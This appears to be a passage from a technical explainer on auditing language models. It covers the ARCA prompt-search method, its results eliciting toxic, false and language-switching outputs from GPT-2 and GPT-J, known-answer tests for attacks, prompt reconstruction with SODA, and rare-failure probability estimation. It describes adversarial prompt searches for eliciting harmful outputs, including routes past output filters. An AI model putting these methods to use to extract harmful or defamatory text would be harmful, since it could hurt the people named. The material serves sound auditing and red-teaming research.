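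GlitchMiner, which searches for faulty tokens, deals with the same weakness in the opposite way, by considering only the current token's near neighbours. Wu and colleagues report that it remained effective when it took one token per step from the estimated ranking instead of eight. A search over the whole vocabulary can't rely on its ranking as much.

### The whole search

The auditor supplies the model, the objective φ, the weight λ, the lengths of the prompt and output, and a threshold that φ has to exceed. ARCA then does the following:

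1. Fill the prompt and the output with random tokens, apart from any that the auditor has fixed.
2. Go to the first prompt position and rank the whole vocabulary using the averaged gradient. Put the k best tokens on the shortlist.
3. Run the model with each shortlisted token in place, calculate the full score, and keep the best one.
4. Stop if the model's greedy completion of the prompt is now exactly o and φ exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 to 4 at the next prompt position.
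5. After the last prompt position, go through the output positions in the same way, with the autoregressive term added to the ranking.
6. Return to the first prompt position and start again. After a fixed number of passes, report failure.

If the auditor has fixed the output, the program skips step 5.

The stopping test needs no separate generation, because the model has just processed the prompt and output together and its predictions for every output position are already available. If each output token is the most probable one given the tokens before it, greedy decoding would have produced that output.

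In the pseudocode, the program picks the best token on the shortlist without comparing it with the current one, so an update can lower the score if the current token isn't on the shortlist. The method is therefore not quite true coordinate ascent, in which no step lowers the score. Allowing these drops may even help, since a search that never accepts a lower score can get stuck. An auditor who prefers the strict version can add the current token to every shortlist.

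Taking gradients at random tokens also helps ARCA avoid getting stuck, much as random draws help GCG. ARCA picks new tokens at every update, so its shortlists can change even when the prompt and output haven't.

Neither feature solves the basic problem with changing one token at a time. Suppose the model gives "New" a probability of 0.05 and "York" 0.8 after it, while "Los" has 0.03 and "Angeles" 0.98 after it. The two city names have similar log-probabilities, −3.2 and −3.5, but to get from "New York" to "Los Angeles", the search has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles". If "York" has a probability of one in a million after "Los", the log-probability of "Los York" is −17.3, and with λ = 1 the objective φ would have to improve by 14 to make up for it. The estimated part of the score correctly ranks "Los" low as long as "York" follows, but this also keeps the search away from "Los Angeles".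 A restart may avoid this by reaching "Los" before "York" is in place.

### What an update costs

Jones and colleagues used 32 random gradients and 32 shortlisted tokens per update, and made at most 50 passes over the prompt and output. They chose 32 because that was the most they could reliably fit in memory.

An update at one position therefore takes 32 forward and 32 backward passes for the gradients, then 32 forward passes for the exact scores. The autoregressive term needs essentially no extra computation. It depends only on the tokens before the position, which are the same in all 32 gradient runs, so any of their forward passes already provides it. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the update takes as long as 128 forward passes, compared with 50,257 for testing the whole vocabulary.

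For a prompt of eight tokens and an output of three, 50 passes over all 11 tokens make 550 updates, equivalent to about 70,000 forward passes, compared with 27.6 million for brute force. The program can run the 32 gradients as one batch and the 32 candidates as another, so on a graphics processor an update takes far less time than 128 separate forward passes. When Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that lead to fixed outputs, ARCA averaged 9.2 seconds to find a solution for two-token outputs and 11.5 seconds for three-token ones, and no run took more than a minute.

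AutoPrompt had the same number of candidates and passes as ARCA, but it takes only one gradient per update. Each update therefore uses about as much compute as 35 forward passes, a little over a quarter of what an ARCA update uses. With the same compute as ARCA, AutoPrompt could have tested about 125 candidates at each position instead of 32. Jones and colleagues report that ARCA was still much faster overall, presumably because it found solutions sooner and stopped.

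### How much the averaging contributes

In a joint search, the autoregressive term makes the ranking account for how probable each output token is. The benefit of averaging is less clear. Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt on fixed outputs to averaging, as the autoregressive term plays no part there. But in that comparison ARCA also used more compute per update and got new shortlists on every pass. Either difference could explain some of the lead, even if the averaged gradient were no more accurate than an ordinary one.

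Skapars, Manino and colleagues (*GPT, But Backwards*, 2025) compared ARCA with GCG, at similar running times, on recovering the exact prompt behind a given output. They wrote their own version of ARCA, which averaged 10 random gradients, and gave each method 700 updates with 700 candidates per update, or about 490,000 tests. They used 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens and TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories.

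When the methods could use the model's complete scores for the next token, ARCA recovered 10.1% of the prompts and GCG recovered 11.8%. ARCA also got fewer individual tokens right, 15.9% compared with 29.1% for GCG. When the methods had only the text of a 25-token output, ARCA recovered 1.6% of the prompts and GCG recovered 1.7%.

These results give no sign that averaging helps, but the test wasn't very fair to ARCA. According to the pseudocode in Skapars and colleagues' paper, their version drew its 700 candidates at random from a shortlist of 128 tokens for a single position, so at least 572 of the tests in each update were repeats. GCG drew its 700 from all the prompt's positions, which gave it 1,280 possible swaps for ten tokens. The task was also stricter than an audit because it required finding one particular prompt, while an auditor can use any prompt that produces the failure.

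A cleaner experiment would run ARCA twice with equal compute, once with 32 gradients and 32 candidates and once with a single gradient and about 125 candidates. The single gradient would have to come from a new random token at each update, so that both runs keep getting new shortlists. An auditor could run this on their own model in an afternoon, using outputs that the model is known to produce from some short prompt.

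## What ARCA found in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues tried ARCA on the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open model that Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in 2021. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests. The 2023 results are useful as a test of the search method and as a record of what two early models did, but they are a poor guide to current chat models.

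### Prompts for 992 toxic comments

In the largest experiment, Jones and colleagues fixed the output and searched only for a prompt. They took the outputs from CivilComments, a collection of 1.8 million online comments with human ratings, keeping comments of at most three tokens that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. This left 68 comments of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. For each comment, they searched for prompts of every length from two to eight tokens. They ran each optimiser from five random starts at each length, which made nearly 35,000 runs per optimiser on each model.

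ARCA nearly always did better than AutoPrompt and GBDA on both models, and its relative lead was largest for the longer comments. GBDA succeeded in fewer than 1% of its runs on three-token comments with GPT-2 and struggled to find any prompts on GPT-J. But ARCA also failed more often than it succeeded on three-token comments.

The searches were fast, especially for one-token comments, where a successful ARCA run averaged 1.9 seconds. (The paper prints "length 2" twice, but the lower figure evidently belongs to one-token comments.) GBDA took 20.4 seconds regardless of length, although each run made eight attempts in parallel. With ARCA's limit of about a minute per run, 35,000 runs would take at most 24 days on one graphics processor.

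Some of the solutions are innocent phrases such as "guinea pig". GPT-2 also writes "losers" after "winners and" and "thief" after "runaway jewel". A high success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has many faults. Jones and colleagues use the success rates to test the optimiser and read the prompts separately to learn about the model.

Other prompts look more worrying. One names a nationality and ends in "functionally", and GPT-2 completes it with "illiterate". This may reflect prejudice, or GPT-2 might add the same word whatever the nationality, because "functionally illiterate" is a common phrase. An auditor would have to change only the nationality and compare the probabilities of "illiterate" to find out. The search doesn't make this comparison, so such a prompt justifies further testing but doesn't yet prove bias.

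### A success rate that leaves out the hardest comments

A search can fail because the method is poor or because no prompt produces the target output. Since each prompt has one greedy completion, GPT-2's two-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,257 of its three-token outputs. Longer prompts remove this limit, and comments that people actually write are probably easier to elicit than random strings.

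Later research supports both points. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) studied prompts made of arbitrary vectors, which give a search more freedom than tokens do. For a given prompt length, their searches could find a prompt for most outputs up to a certain length, beyond which the success rate fell sharply. This limit was higher for natural text than for random tokens.

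For single tokens, the limit seems to matter little. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) describes a search for up to ten tokens that, when added to Wikipedia text, would make a model predict the true next token. The search succeeded in over 97% of 5,000 cases, but the Wikipedia text usually made that token fairly likely already. ARCA had no such text to build on, and Jones and colleagues also banned prompts that repeat words from the output, which rules out some easy solutions.

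To allow for impossible targets, Jones and colleagues also calculated a normalised success rate. It counts only the comments for which at least one run of any optimiser found a prompt. If there are N comments and the optimisers together solve M of them,

normalised rate = plain rate × N/M

For three-token comments on GPT-2, averaged over all prompt lengths, the normalised rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

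This normalisation overstates every optimiser's success rate, because it also excludes comments that have a suitable prompt which all three optimisers missed. Suppose that 70 of 100 comments have a suitable prompt, that the three optimisers together solve 40 of those, and that ARCA succeeds in 116 of its 500 runs. ARCA's success rate is then 23% over all comments, 33% over the 70 solvable ones, and 58% after normalisation. A single optimiser tested alone with five runs per comment could never score below 20%, because a comment counts only if at least one of its five runs succeeds.

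The normalisation raises all the rates by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison between optimisers. ARCA's two-to-one lead over AutoPrompt is therefore more informative than the 58% figure. Skapars and colleagues later avoided the problem by producing their target outputs from known prompts, so every target had a solution.

Because the outputs were fixed, this lead comes from ARCA's averaged gradients, and perhaps its extra compute, but not from the autoregressive term.

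### Prompts that lead to senators' names

Jones and colleagues next searched for prompts that lead to the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. Many of the results were just lists of capitalised words, so they repeated the search with lowercase prompts only. These are the average success rates over all prompt lengths:

| Model | Prompts allowed | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
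| GPT-2 | Any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA's success rate never exceeded 5%. The lowercase rule cut AutoPrompt's success rate by about half on both models but cut ARCA's by only about a quarter, so ARCA's advantage was greater on the harder task.

Some of the prompts revealed factual errors. GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas, and "Kansas Treasurer" with "John Kennedy", a former treasurer of Louisiana. Other prompts led to outdated facts, such as "Rick Scott" for "Florida governor" and "Tommy Tuberville" for "football Cincinnati coach".

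Scott was governor until January 2019, and OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. "Florida governor Rick Scott" was correct for most of the period when people wrote GPT-2's training text. A base model predicts how a text continues, and an old news article would continue this way. The output is a good prediction of the article's next words, but it is a failure if someone uses the model to look up facts.

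The objective also rewards any prompt that leads to the name, whether or not the resulting statement is true, so a person has to sort the results into errors and correct statements. For example, "Signing retired astronaut" leads to "Mark Kelly", who is a retired astronaut. An auditor who wants only errors could hold part of the prompt fixed, such as by starting it with the name of a state that the senator doesn't represent.

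Similar errors turned up in later models. In *CALM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to write prompts that bring up senators' names and tested these prompts on models up to Llama-3-8B. One of the errors they list is a text that still describes Pat Roberts as a senator for Kansas, although he left office in 2021. Their test was easier than ARCA's because any senator's name anywhere in the reply counted as a success.

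### Harmless prompts with toxic outputs

The remaining experiments did not fix the output in advance. A toxicity search succeeded if the model's greedy completion of the prompt matched the output exactly, at least one output token had a toxicity probability above 0.5, and every prompt token had one below 0.01. Prompts were two to six tokens long, and each output was within one token of its prompt's length.

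ARCA reliably found such pairs for all these lengths on both models, while AutoPrompt never found one. The paper gives the number of restarts as five in the text and 200 in a caption. Even with five restarts for each of the 15 combinations of lengths on each model, AutoPrompt failed in all 150 attempts. If its true success rate had been 2%, the chance of this would have been about 5%.

Jones and colleagues credit the autoregressive term, which includes each output token's own probability in the ranking. AutoPrompt lacks both this term and gradient averaging, so the comparison can't by itself separate their effects. But AutoPrompt also lacked averaging in the fixed-output experiment, where it succeeded about half as often as ARCA, so the lack of averaging is unlikely to explain its drop to zero. Running ARCA with the autoregressive term and a single gradient would settle the question.

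Jones and colleagues also searched for prompts that start with a celebrity's name, and report finding hundreds that lead GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities. Many of the statements printed in the paper are sexual or falsely accuse the person of a crime. These would be serious failures in a public product, since a false accusation can harm someone even if the prompt was strange.

Other results are more false alarms from the single-token score, such as "bull elephant" after "Roger Federer has a herd African metallic". Several of the prompts that count as harmless also contain words such as "alleged" or "underage", which have low toxicity scores by themselves but make an accusation a fairly natural continuation. The model's output is still bad in these cases, but less surprising than the scores suggest.

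### French and German prompts with English outputs

For the language search, Jones and colleagues required the prompt's tokens to have an average French or German score above 0.5 and the output's tokens to have an average English score above 0.5. They excluded punctuation because its language scores were unreliable. On GPT-2, with 200 restarts, ARCA found some pairs at every length they tried, and AutoPrompt again found none. ARCA failed more often here than in the toxicity search, and Jones and colleagues suspect that language switches are harder to find.

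Many of the printed pairs are completions of English words rather than switches of language. An output token with no leading space joins onto the last word of the prompt. GPT-2 continues the French word "trop" with "ical cycl", the beginning of "tropical cyclone". It continues "par" with "allelism", and the German words "Typ" and "ob" with "ical of" and "tains the". An auditor could exclude such cases by requiring the first output token to start with a space.

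That rule wouldn't catch everything. The search also accepted "sow" as German, and GPT-2 continued it with "the seeds". Many other outputs are only "of the" or "in the", which are so common in English that GPT-2 may write them after almost any unfamiliar string. The best examples, such as "naissance duée" followed by "of the French", contain recognisable French. But none of these outputs show how GPT-2 would continue a proper French sentence, which is what a French speaker would want to know.

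### More natural prompts on GPT-J

Jones and colleagues found that ARCA's prompts for GPT-J looked more natural than those for GPT-2, even without a perplexity term in the objective. They took 100 prompts of each length from two to eight tokens, all leading to two-token toxic comments, and measured their perplexity with a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2.

The average log-perplexity was 1.8 lower for GPT-J's prompts. The difference ranged from 0.6 to 5.0 depending on prompt length, and was largest for short prompts. If these are natural logarithms, a difference of 1.8 means the perplexity was about six times lower.

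Despite their lower perplexity, the prompts still didn't read like normal text. Randomly chosen examples include "try installing little" and "it utterly computer" for GPT-J, and "spew pointlessellectual" for GPT-2. The GPT-J examples mostly consist of whole words, but they aren't sentences.

Jones and colleagues take the result as a sign that ARCA returns more natural prompts as models grow. They may be right, but they compared only two models, which differed in training data as well as size. The comparison also includes only successful searches. In the senator experiment, ARCA succeeded less often on GPT-J. If the same was true here, the GPT-J prompts may have come from easier comments, which are more likely to have a natural prompt. Comparing prompts only for comments that ARCA solved on both models would remove this problem.

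### Trying GPT-2's prompts on GPT-3

An auditor without access to a model's weights could search for prompts on a smaller model and hope that they also work on the larger one. To test this, Jones and colleagues took 100 random three-token prompts that make GPT-2 write two-token toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3.

GPT-3 produced the same first token for 50 of the 100 prompts but the same complete output for only four. The researchers judged 21 of its outputs toxic, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 30%.

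This is some evidence of transfer, but the test lacks a baseline. The prompts came from the fixed-output experiment, which didn't require a prompt to be harmless, and many of the printed examples contain swear words or insults. GPT-3 might write toxic text just as often after other three-word strings of the same kind. The first-token match has a similar weakness, because two models trained on English text will often agree on the next token anyway. Jones and colleagues call the model "davinci-002" and don't say whether OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, which could also affect the result.

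Results are mixed on whether other kinds of prompts transfer between models. *RLPrompt* (2022) reports that largely gibberish prompts for language tasks keep much of their effect on other models, and that prompts from smaller models can work as well or better on larger ones. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found that machine-made prompts perform worse when used on another model. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) studied irrelevant prompts that affect a model's benchmark scores, and found that those for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct generally transferred poorly to other models.

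These prompts were meant to change a model's performance on a task, so they are only indirect evidence about failures. Still, transfer seems to depend heavily on the two models involved. Trying old prompts is a quick first test of a new model, but if they cause no failures, an auditor with access to the model's weights should run a new search.

### Whether users would meet these failures

Users could easily encounter some of these failures. People do write "Oklahoma Senator" and "Florida governor", and a wrong or outdated name after them is a realistic mistake. Users are unlikely to type strings like "faire affluent lieu versdu". Most of the toxic completions come from prompts between these extremes, which contain a familiar name or topic in a strange string of words.

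Ordinary users may run into failures that are rare in tests, a concern that also motivates the later auditing method *BLOOM-WILT*. The concern is reasonable when many different prompts can trigger the failure, but it hardly applies when the failure needs one particular string of odd words. An auditor can tell which kind ARCA has found by rewriting the prompt as a normal sentence on the same subject and checking whether the model still fails.

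The outputs are also very short. The fixed ones have at most three tokens, and the next few words could change their meaning. After "fans go", GPT-2 produces "crazy", which is on the list of toxic comments but would fit a cheerful concert report. An auditor should let the model continue for a few sentences before deciding that it has failed.

Toxic completions are easier to find in GPT-2 and GPT-J because they are base models, with no training against such output. A chat model also receives the user's text inside a conversation, so it is more likely to answer a fragment like "runaway jewel" with a question than with the word "thief". The toxicity results are therefore the least likely to carry over to current models. Outdated facts are more likely to persist, because they come from old training data, which safety training doesn't update.

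## What it means when a search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor runs ARCA for a day, looking for French prompts that the model answers in English, and finds none. Either no such prompt exists at the lengths ARCA searched, or ARCA missed it, and the empty result doesn't show which. If ARCA had found a prompt, anyone could confirm the failure by running it.

How much a failed search should change the auditor's mind depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Call this pass rate r. If no prompt exists, the search always fails, and if one exists, it fails with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule,

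odds that a prompt exists after the search = (1 − r) × odds before it

If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a failure exists and the search finds nothing, that probability falls to 47% when the search's pass rate, r, is 11%, to 9% when r is 90%, and to 1% when r is 99%. The auditor can estimate r by running the search on cases where a solution is known to exist.

### Tests with known answers

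The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Researchers kept publishing defences meant to stop small changes to a picture from altering its classification. They typically tested a defence by running an attack, and counted the attack's failure as evidence that the defence worked. Other researchers kept breaking these defences.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for such attacks. The test keeps every layer of the defended network except the last, which is replaced with a new layer that has only two answers. The new layer is trained on many random alterations of one picture, some well under the permitted amount and some exactly at it, and must separate the two groups perfectly. Each picture in the second group is then a permitted change that flips the answer, so the attack has something to find. If it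 still finds nothing, its failure on the original network is very weak evidence that the network is robust.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the check. In one case, the attack solved only 4% of the tests because a programming error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack solved every test and cut the defence's accuracy under attack from the published 60% to at most 1%.

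Another defence combined a classifier with a detector for altered pictures, but its evaluation had not accounted for the detector. A new attack on both parts reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%. Similarly, when an auditor tests a language model together with an output filter, the known solutions have to get past the filter too.

Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient. One flawed evaluation passed because the attack worked but the researchers had called it incorrectly. They used it to push images away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the correct label, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The check missed this mistake because it starts only with images the classifier labels correctly. An auditor could make a similar mistake by formatting prompts correctly in the tests but incorrectly in the real search.

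The tests also need to be suitably difficult, because almost any search passes a very easy test, and a search good enough for the real task can fail a very hard one. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always passes. Random guessing with the same number of model runs should then do much worse. Passing after this adjustment only shows that the search can handle tests of that difficulty, so researchers should report the difficulty along with the score.

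### How ARCA and GBDA did on GPT-2

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) extended this reasoning to language models. They first tested ARCA and GBDA, letting each change up to 30 tokens of a harmless conversation to try to make the model write a short toxic phrase. On Vicuna, an early open chat model with some training against such output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

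The chat format made the task harder than the one in the ARCA paper. A chat program puts fixed tokens around the user's text, including some that open the model's turn. The search can't change these tokens, and they separate the text it edits from the target output. In the original experiments, the output came immediately after the edited text, and solutions such as the prompt "guinea" for the output "pig" relied on that. If a new-turn marker follows "guinea", the model has to begin a reply instead of finishing a phrase, so this easy kind of solution no longer works.

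Distance had a large effect on one of the three models. On a chat version of LLaMA without safety training, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the user's question and 2% when they came before it. On GPT-2 the rates were 84% and 67%. Both GPT-2 rates are higher than ARCA's success rates on three-token comments in the original paper, despite the fixed tokens. But the search used 30 tokens here, compared with at most eight in the original paper, and counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

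To find out whether Vicuna resisted attack or the searches were too weak to succeed, Carlini and colleagues built tests by brute force. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for instance, but it will probably write a closing bracket if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [". They chose rare outputs that about one sequence in a million produced (a prevalence of 10⁻⁶). The search then had to find any sequence that led to the same output. Because brute force had already found one, a failure meant that the search had missed a sequence that existed.

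The tests let the search change between 2 and 20 tokens. Because the scores were so low, Carlini and colleagues repeated the tests with more tokens than the known solution had:

| Tokens the search could change | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

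Even 11.1% may overstate how well ARCA searches. With the settings from its paper, a full run on ten tokens takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Trying that many random sequences would solve about 6% of tests with a prevalence of one in a million. If Carlini and colleagues used similar settings, ARCA did only about twice as well as random guessing.

Carlini and colleagues stress that they were asking the searches to control the output from a distance, which nobody had designed them to do. They also ran the tests only on GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much computation, and assumed that a search that fails there is unlikely to do better on a harder model. They concluded that the failures on Vicuna were no evidence that the model was sound. They conjectured that a better text search would succeed, partly because altered images had made several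 models that accept images write the toxic phrases every time. Stronger searches such as GCG soon succeeded where these two had failed.

### Reconstructing the exact prompt

A stricter test with a known answer is to give the search a model's output and check whether it recovers the exact prompt that produced it. Skapars and colleagues compared ARCA and GCG on this task and developed their own search for it, SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam).

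The objective depends on how much of the output the search can see. Suppose it sees only the text y, which the model wrote by greedy decoding. For a candidate prompt x′, the loss is

Σᵢ [ maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

Each term is the gap between the most probable token and the target token. The loss is zero when greedy decoding from x′ gives y, and many different prompts can achieve that.

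If the search also has access to the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the loss can be the distance between those probabilities and the ones that x′ produces. The original prompt x has a loss of zero, and another prompt is very unlikely to match it on all 50,257 probabilities, so the loss should have a unique minimum at x. When Skapars and colleagues tested this with complete probabilities, every prompt that reached zero was the original. In principle, a minimum above zero would prove that no prompt produces the target probabilities, but a search can't establish that the lowest loss it has found is the minimum.

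Like GBDA, SODA searches over blends of tokens by adjusting a score for every token at every position. It adjusts the scores with Adam, a standard method for training neural networks that smooths the gradient over recent steps. After each step, SODA shrinks all the scores by a fixed percentage, so a token's lead fades unless the gradient keeps raising its score. It also checks whether the highest-scoring tokens form a solution. It clears the past gradient information stored by Adam every 50 steps and restarts from random scores every 1,500 steps.

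On TinyStories-33M, the small model trained on children's stories, SODA recovered 79.5% of 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens. The next-best method recovered 19.7%, and ARCA and GCG recovered fewer. Much of SODA's gain comes from details that look minor. It recovered only 20.0% without the shrinking and 44.2% without the resets.

The average hides a steep fall with length:

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
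|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

Natural text is easier to recover than random tokens. At the same lengths, SODA recovered 87.6% of openings from Reddit comments and 95.7% from children's stories like those in the model's training data. With 100 different starting points, it recovered individual sentences of up to 17 tokens. But it recovered none of 5,000 messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal details, and ordinary requests to a chat model are often longer.

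This is progress in search, but an auditor can't use most of it directly. The 79.5% result requires the complete probabilities that the unknown prompt produced. An auditor looking for an unseen failure doesn't have these probabilities and at best knows the text of a bad reply. SODA recovered 3.6% of the prompts from 25 tokens of text alone.

An auditor also doesn't need the original prompt, only one that works. Skapars and colleagues don't report how often SODA found any working prompt, but their figures allow an estimate. In a shorter test with prompts of up to three tokens, SODA was given one token of output text and recovered the original prompt 0.7% of the time. Of the prompts that reached a loss of zero, 98.2% were not the original, so the other 1.8% were. SODA must therefore have found a working prompt in roughly 0.7/1.8, or 39%, of cases. For 25-token outputs, the same calculation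 gives about 17%. Both pass rates are much higher than 3.6%, but SODA still failed to find a working prompt within its 1,000 steps in most cases, although one of three tokens or fewer always existed.

Skapars and colleagues propose using SODA to check a claim that a model produced some harmful text. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. If it finds nothing in that time, they conclude with 90% confidence that any prompt behind the text has a different length. This treats the search's success rate as the probability that the conclusion is true. A failed search divides the odds of a four-token prompt by ten. That lowers an even chance to 9%, but someone who was 99% sure of a four-token prompt beforehand should still be about 91% sure. The 90% rate also applies to random prompts with complete output probabilities, which a harmful text copied from a screenshot lacks.

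### Estimating a probability instead of finding an example

Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability that a random input from a specified distribution makes the model write a particular token, rather than searching for an input that does. A number like 10⁻⁷ is more informative than "nothing found", as long as it is roughly right.

Random sampling can't measure such a number with 65,536 runs, so Wu and Hilton turn to importance sampling. The program draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which the failure is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, then

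Σ p(x) · 1[failure] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[failure]

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, in which each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x).

Suppose a model fails only when two particular positions both contain a semicolon, and each position independently contains one with probability 0.001. The probability of failure is then 10⁻⁶, so 65,536 random inputs would contain 0.07 failures on average. If q raises the probability of a semicolon to 0.1 at both positions, one input in 100 causes a failure, and each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.1)², or 10⁻⁴. The estimate is 1/100 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, which is correct and is based on about 655 failures among 65,536 inputs.

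A single run can give a badly wrong estimate when q doesn't raise the probability of some of the failures. Suppose two question marks at the same positions also cause the failure, again with probability 10⁻⁶, so that the true total is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Raising the semicolon's probability leaves slightly less for everything else, and 65,536 draws from q have only about a 5% chance of including a pair of question marks. The estimate will therefore usually be 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with no sign of the error in the output. If a run does include a pair, that one input adds about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ and makes the estimate ten times too high. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct.

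A good q has to make failing inputs common, and Wu and Hilton use gradients to build it. Their first sampler, ITGIS (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling), treats each position separately and sets

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

Here sᵢ(v) is the slope of the target token's logit with respect to token v at position i, averaged over inputs drawn from q, and the temperature T controls how strongly the slopes affect the odds of each token. This is HotFlip's linear estimate with averaged gradients, as in ARCA, but it is used to change these odds instead of to select the best token. Because q and the slopes depend on each other, the program alternates between updating them over 256 batches.

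ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens, such as when a model writes the target only if the last two tokens are identical. The second sampler, MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling), can represent them because its distribution q raises the probability of whole inputs according to the target's logit. MHIS explores these inputs by a random walk adapted from GCG. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to propose a new token, and accepts or rejects the swap by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probability under q.

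Wu and Hilton tested both on the same small models as random sampling, again with about 65,536 runs per estimate and targets as rare as one in a billion. They used eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words and Spanish words, with every token drawn independently, and up to 256 targets for each kind. They scored an estimate q̂ of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

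p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD (extrapolates from internal activity) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |

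Both samplers beat the constant guess, which stands in for random sampling. ITGIS got worse as the models grew, and Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Even the best result on the four-layer model, a loss of 1.48, is rough. A method that always overestimated by a factor of 11 would get the same loss, compared with a factor of 36 for the constant guess.

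These figures also make the methods look more accurate than they would be for an auditor. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that an auditor doesn't know those probabilities. They repeated the comparison with unadjusted estimates and a loss that stays finite at zero. Both samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets.

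### When no example can be found

An importance sampler that never draws a failing input has no failures to weight, so it estimates their probability as zero. Like a prompt search, it fails when failing inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse in practice. Although nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, we can estimate the probability of that hash as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ because the outputs behave like random numbers.

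Activation extrapolation is an attempt to apply this reasoning to a language model. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a description to the internal activity, and calculates how often such activity would produce the failure. One such method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), takes the model's final internal state on each of 65,536 random inputs and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part of every state with the second part of every other, which gives more than four billion artificial states, and counts how many would make the model write the target.

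A smaller example shows why recombining parts helps. Suppose an input fails only when both its parts are unusual, and each part is unusual one time in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten have an unusual first part and about ten have an unusual second part, but probably none has both, so none fails. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million pairs, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 fail, or one in a million.

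QLD's estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so some of the artificial states may never occur. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, QLD avoided estimates of zero but overestimated, most of all for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with more samples but levelled off while still worse than the two samplers, so it is limited by the independence assumption rather than by the number of samples.

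Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. It starts with many internal states and measures how far the target's logit lies below the highest other logit in each. It discards the states with the largest gaps, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that widens the gap past the current cutoff. It then repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the states are kept in each of six rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁶. The states come from a fitted distribution, so some may not correspond to any real input.

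The better method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD's estimates tend to be too high. For an audit of a catastrophic failure, a method that tends to overestimate the risk may be the better choice, though false alarms also take up time.

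Neither method produces a prompt, so nobody can check the estimate by running an example, and the developer learns little about what the failure looks like. Researchers have tried both methods only on single output tokens from very small models, whereas developers worry about long replies and actions.

### Failures that greedy decoding hides

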